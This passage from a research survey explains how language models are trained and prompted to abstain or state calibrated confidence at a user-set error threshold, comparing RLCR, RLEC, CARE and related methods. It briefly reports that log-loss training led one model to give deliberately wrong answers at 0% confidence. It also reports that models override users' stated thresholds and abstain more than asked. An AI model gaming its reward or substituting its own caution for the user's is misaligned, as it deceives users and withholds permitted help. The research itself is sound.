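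A model may also apply its own view of how bad an error is instead of the user's. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specifies. This is consistent with GPT-4o abstaining well above the stated threshold, as though errors were worse than the prompt implied. A developer who sets a low threshold for harmless questions may therefore still get a cautious model.

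### Do newer models do better?

Models probably do adjust their decisions when a mistake would be more serious, at least when the decisions aren't about their own answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models, the strongest of them GPT-5.6 Terra, on decisions about outside facts. In one task, the model read a patient's details and decided whether to test for chronic kidney disease. The other tasks were to identify the hidden enemy in transcripts of the party game Werewolf and to predict the results of social science experiments.

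Smolin and Wilder gave the stakes in three equivalent forms. A prompt might tell the model to order a test if the chance of disease is above 10%, state that a missed case is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary test, or offer a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise. In all three, the model should order the test when the chance of disease is above 10%. They used four such thresholds, from 5% to 33%, and estimated the probability at which each model actually switched to ordering the test.

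GPT-5.6 Terra switched close to the right point in all three forms. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B switched further from it, and weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted their other responses over 90% as well as everything else they had said about the case. That makes Jeffrey's division of labour look practical, with the model supplying a probability and a person or program specifying how bad each mistake would be.

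But ordering a test for a patient is different from withholding one's own answer. Moon found that Qwen3-14B responded fairly well to a threshold when the prompt supplied the probability (0.46 on the same scale). On real questions, however, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 percentage points. The closest evidence on strong models is Kalai and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, in which four frontier models still answered too often at the stricter thresholds. None of these experiments included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown.

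All the tests also told the model, in numbers, how bad a mistake would be. Wu and colleagues note that real risks more often appear as details in the text, such as a patient's other illnesses. Someone who asks whether magnesium helps with sleep may not mention that they plan to stop a treatment that works. The model can help by asking what they are taking now, since the answer could completely change the advice.

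## Training one model to follow a stated risk level

Stating a penalty in the prompt often doesn't make a model more careful. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,273 medical exam questions with "I don't know" as an option. No model chose it, even when the prompt set a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, although the models got 6% to 36% of the questions wrong. Several teams have therefore put the penalty into the training reward.

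### One penalty per model

The simplest version gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above 50%. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and tested it on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to read. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. A model trained with a reward that treated "I don't know" as an error got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. Compared with that model, the TruthRL model gave about 4 percentage points fewer right answers and 20 points fewer wrong ones.

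Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each value of the penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B on 2,538 hard mathematics problems.

| Penalty for an error | Implied threshold t | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
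| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and hardly any right answers. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed 2.5 points of wrong answers but also 19 points of right ones, which is worthwhile only for someone who loses more than about 7.6 times as much from an error as they gain from a right answer. Each copy of the model suits one kind of user, so a company serving many kinds would have to train and run many copies.

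### Putting the threshold in the prompt

One model could serve users with different risk tolerances if it adjusted to a threshold in the prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026, first posted December 2025) tried to train such a model at ByteDance in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. (This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who tested models on stated payoffs.) For each training question, the ByteDance team drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and deducted t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed for tests.

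Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with GRPO, but it declined to answer about as often whatever the threshold t was. It also declined too much at t = 0, where wrong answers aren't penalized, so it often scored below a model trained on correctness alone. Errors became rarer during training, but a stricter threshold didn't improve the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to the noise of learning many thresholds at once. Their published results stop at step 60, so the training may also have been too short.

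Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success with one model whose prompt stated a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. It declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but the rate increased by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 for the separate copies. If a model ignores the stated penalty, training on a mixture of penalties has the same effect as training on their average, which here is 3.6. A model trained on a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the model given the penalty in its prompt.

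### Averaging over every threshold

After this failure, Wu and colleagues removed the threshold, t, from the prompt. The model states a confidence, q, and a program shows the answer only if q is at least t. The model's reward is its average score over all the thresholds the program might use.

The calculation resembles the earlier one for a test that draws t evenly between 0 and 1. Multiplying the scoring rule by 1 − t doesn't change when answering pays, and any answer that the program shows then earns v − t, where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program shows the answer at every threshold up to q, so the average score is

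∫₀^q (v − t) dt = qv − q²/2

Doubling this gives 2qv − q². Since v² = v, this equals v − (q − v)², the reward that RLCR uses. Training with RLCR is therefore equivalent to training for users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

A developer who cares more about some thresholds can give each one a weight, w(t). When an answer has true chance p of being right, the slope of the expected score is then (p − q) × w(q), so stating q = p is still best wherever the weight is positive. Wu and colleagues also tried the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is largest for thresholds near 0 and 1. Starting the average at a small threshold ε to keep it finite, the score becomes

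if right: ln q − ln ε

if wrong: ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − ε)

This is the log score plus constants. The result is an instance of a general theorem that Mark Schervish published in 1989, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues. Under the theorem, every sufficiently regular proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted mix of decisions at different thresholds, and every such mix is proper. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing which stakes to care about.

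The table shows how much a model loses on average, compared with stating the true chance, when it overstates its confidence by 9 points.

| True chance | Stated | Extra loss, squared error | Extra loss, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.008 | 0.144 |

Squared error penalises the two mistakes equally, while the log score penalises the second nearly nine times as heavily. A stated 99% misleads only users whose thresholds lie between 90% and 99%, for whom an error is very harmful. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) suggests that the heavier penalty may be desirable when one type of error does far more harm than the other.

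A developer could also choose the weights to suit a particular product. If everyone who uses a medical app needs at least 80% confidence before acting on an answer, the developer could put all the weight above 80%. The score would then treat a stated 20% and a stated 60% the same, because nobody would act on either. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) shows how a developer who is unsure what users need can choose weights that limit the worst case over a given set of possibilities. In experiments on synthetic data, those weights improved the worst-case guarantee but didn't consistently improve the fitted models.

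Averaging over thresholds also avoids a problem that Damani and colleagues found with log loss: training with it sometimes led a model to give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. Here a deliberately wrong answer with the lowest confidence scores 0, while an honest attempt scores above 0 on average, because the program shows it only at thresholds below p. The constants in the log score above act as a bonus for right answers, just large enough to ensure this.

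### A small model beside GPT-5

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with both rewards and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. Their main measure, the SNR gain, starts from the ratio of right answers to wrong answers that the program shows, averaged over all thresholds. It divides this by the same ratio when the program shows everything, then takes the logarithm. An answer with confidence q appears at a share q of the thresholds, so the measure simplifies to

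gain = log(average confidence in right answers / average confidence in wrong answers)

| | Right | Gain | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before this training | 29% | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Correctness-only | 36% | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Equal weights (squared error) | 40% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Extreme thresholds weighted (log) | 36% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
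| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

(The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE.)

If the logarithm is natural, a gain of 0.80 means the small model was on average 2.2 times as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones. For GPT-5 the ratio was 1.2. GPT-5 solved many more of the problems, but its confidence was a less reliable sign of which ones it had solved.

The gain exaggerates the difference, because it tends to be lower for more accurate models. A perfectly calibrated model that is 90% sure of half its answers and 50% sure of the rest has a gain of 0.29, while one that is 50% sure of half and 10% sure of the rest has a gain of 0.58. The small model still leads by a wide margin on AUROC, which is a fairer comparison. The two models had about the same calibration error. Wu and colleagues had also trained the small model for this task on similar problems, but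 only asked GPT-5 for a number.

The small model's advantage disappeared on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. Without further training, the squared-error version got 5.8% right and had a gain of 0.41, an AUROC of 0.70 and a calibration error of 0.46. GPT-5 scored 0.50, 0.84 and 0.10 on the last three measures. The training carried over to some extent, since the original Qwen model had a gain of 0.07 and a calibration error of 0.82. But the trained model must still be badly overconfident, because its calibration error was 0.46 when only 6% of its answers were right. That error was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but well above Grok 4's 0.31, although the paper's abstract describes the model's calibration as on par with both.

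Leaving the decision to a program can also reject good answers if the model's stated confidence levels are coarse. When Mohamadi and colleagues applied the 91% threshold to an RLCR model on their mathematics problems, it got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong, while their copy trained with a penalty of 10 got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong. About 41% of the RLCR model's answers had a stated confidence between 83% and 91%, so they fell below the threshold, although as a group they were right 92% of the time. Accepting them would have closed about a third of the gap in score between the two models.

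### How the division removes the penalty

In October 2026, another ByteDance team, He, He and colleagues, returned to the original plan of stating t in the prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, they trace the earlier failure largely to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which also causes overconfidence about chance outcomes.

They found that most groups of sampled answers contained only one or two different rewards. If all the rewards are the same, the group teaches nothing. If there are two, only their order survives the division. When a share f of the answers gets the higher reward, H, and the rest get the lower one, L, the standard deviation is (H − L) × √(f(1 − f)), so the gap H − L cancels and leaves

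advantage of the higher reward = √((1 − f)/f)

advantage of the lower reward = −√(f/(1 − f))

For example, take a group with six wrong answers and two that decline. The table gives the advantage of declining.

| | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|
| With the division | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Without the division | +0.75 | +6.75 |

With the division, this group pushes the model equally strongly towards declining at both thresholds, so the model doesn't learn from it to treat them differently. The penalty's size still has some effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals, which were rare and became rarer during training. Sampling 16 answers per question instead of 8 didn't solve the problem.

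The same cancellation removes any extra weight on dangerous questions. But the division can't fully explain the failure, because Mohamadi and colleagues left it out and their single model still responded only weakly to the penalty. Leaving it out may be why the model responded at all.

### Keeping the signal without losing stability

The new method, RLEC, subtracts the group's mean but leaves out the division. This exposes a second problem, because the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. At t = 0.99 the penalty for an error is 99 points, so a few strict questions can dominate an update and leave the model learning little from lenient ones.

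RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b. A right answer earns (1 − t)^b, a wrong one loses t(1 − t)^(b−1), and declining still earns 0. The expected reward for answering is

(1 − t)^(b−1) × (p − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t, whatever the value of b. At t = 0.9, an error costs 9 points if b is 0, 2.8 if b is 0.5, and 0.9 if b is 1.

During training, b rises steadily from 0 to 1, which gives the model a strong signal early on and steadier updates later. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the thresholds fairly early, but how often it declined to answer swung sharply. With b fixed at 1, it hardly distinguished them. With b fixed at 0.5, it took about 400 steps to distinguish them, but it ended with slightly better calibration and a slightly higher score than under the gradual schedule. The researchers preferred the schedule because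 it preserved accuracy better, especially on hard mathematics. They ran each setting only once, so small differences between the final scores mean little.

### What the repaired model does

The RLEC team trained Qwen3-4B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematics and half HotpotQA questions with some of the evidence removed. They prompted the model to answer only if its confidence was at least t, with t between 0 and 0.9.

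On eight test sets, raising t from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the 4B model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% specified in the prompt. The team also retrained a model by the earlier ByteDance method with the same prompt, and that model's behaviour barely changed with t, so the prompt's wording doesn't explain the improvement.

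The RLEC model responds to small changes in t. On competition mathematics, the share of questions it declined to answer rose fairly smoothly as t increased in steps of 0.01, and kept rising up to 0.95, which is beyond the range used in training. The RLCR model gave its confidence only in multiples of 10%, so a program using those numbers couldn't adjust the model's behaviour in smaller steps.

The next table compares the two methods on the 30B model. The shortfall is how far accuracy on answered questions fell below t, averaged over ten values of t and counted as zero where accuracy reached t. The score is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for declining.

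| | All questions pooled: RLCR | RLEC | Eight test sets weighted equally: RLCR | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right when answering everything | 64.2% | 64.1% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Shortfall | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.092 | 0.083 |
| Score | 0.236 | 0.261 | 0.146 | 0.188 |

RLEC's higher score comes from the factual questions. RLCR was slightly ahead on four of the five mathematics and science sets. When He and colleagues compared error rates with both methods answering the same number of questions, neither was consistently better. RLEC seems to have improved how closely the model follows the threshold more than its ability to recognise its own errors.

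At 4B, RLCR had the better pooled score (0.235 against 0.214), but RLEC had a much smaller shortfall (0.013 against 0.090). The shortfall is misleading here because it counts a model's accuracy as zero at any threshold where the model declines every question. At t = 0.9, this adds 0.09 to the average. RLCR's shortfall was exactly 0.090 on four of the eight sets, so it probably reflects extreme caution at one threshold rather than overconfidence.

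On SimpleQA, models trained with RLEC remained overconfident. The shortfall was 0.381 for the 4B model and 0.368 for the 30B model, hardly better than after correctness-only training (0.389 and 0.372). A shortfall of 0.368 implies that the 30B model's answers were right only about 9% of the time, averaged over the thresholds above zero, compared with 8.3% when it answered everything. Its score still improved, from −0.31 to −0.13, because it answered fewer of these questions about obscure facts, though it had not learned which facts it knew.

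### A second test, with less success

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, published a similar experiment earlier the same month. They trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, without the division, and gave a reward of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". This is RLEC's reward with b fixed at 1. Training used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and the main tests used 0.65 and 0.85.

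When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions the model answered fell by only 2.0 percentage points. It fell by 2.2 points in a control run where the prompt stated different thresholds but the reward always used 0.75, so the small drop can't be credited to a reward that varied with the stated threshold. Training did make the model more careful overall. It answered 28% of TriviaQA questions, down from 79%, and its error rate on those it answered fell from 43% to 22%.

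Terven and colleagues point out that a model can learn about the threshold t from this reward only when the sampled responses to a question include both answers and refusals. If every response is an answer, changing t shifts all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes the shift. This may also help explain why RLEC failed when b stayed at 1.

Terven and colleagues also used only about 12,000 sampled responses per run, while RLEC used about 1.2 million, and their model answered without reasoning first. The result is therefore weak evidence against RLEC, but it suggests that leaving out the division isn't enough on its own.

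A separate selector worked better. Terven and colleagues trained a second copy of the model to judge whether a proposed answer was right, calibrated its estimates on other questions, and had a program show the answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold t. On TriviaQA, this system answered 30.9% of questions with an error rate of 14.5%. Using the original model's own judgement, calibrated in the same way, it answered 20.2% with an error rate of 23.0%. The selector answered fewer questions at higher thresholds, about 41% at 0.65 and 21% at 0.85. On a different question set, NQ-Open, it scored slightly below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher.

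Some users may care more about how many errors they get overall than about a confidence threshold. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* introduces a training method for them called CARE. It pools the model's answers to many questions, finds the confidence threshold above which at most, say, 5% are wrong, and rewards right answers for being above that threshold and wrong ones for being below it. On mathematics, a model trained with CARE could answer 42.4% of questions while keeping errors to 5%, compared with 0.8% for RLCR and none for the reward that weights extreme thresholds.

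The gap is so large partly because models that give round numbers score poorly on this measure. If a third of a model's answers share the top confidence and 6% of those are wrong, no cut-off meets the 5% limit and the model scores zero. CARE also doesn't train the model to state accurate probabilities. Its main reward favours a higher number for any answer more likely right than wrong, and two further rewards for varied numbers keep the confidences from bunching together. The resulting confidences are useful for ranking answers, but a stated 80% doesn't reliably mean an 80% chance of being right.

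### Where the threshold comes from

All the experiments with a threshold in the prompt used a number chosen for the model. Users rarely give one, so the model would have to infer the stakes from the message. A developer could try to train the model to do this by describing a situation in the prompt and using t only in the reward. One version of the magnesium question might come from someone thinking of buying a bottle, with t = 0.5, and another from someone about to give up an insomnia treatment that works, with t = 0.9. The developer would still have to choose the thresholds by judging how bad a mistake would be for each user. The model might also learn a cruder rule, such as declining whenever a message mentions a treatment. Pairs of prompts that differ only in the stakes would help detect this, because the model's decision whether to answer should change between them while its stated confidence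 stays the same.

All of these methods also need an answer key. Mathematics and trivia have one, but the magnesium question doesn't. Experts could grade the strength of the evidence to provide a key, and the reward could then penalise overstating that strength more heavily when the stakes are higher. No such key could cover the whole question of how many immigrants a country should admit. If a user told a model to answer only when it is 90% sure, the model could apply that instruction only to the factual parts, such as whether immigration raises rents.
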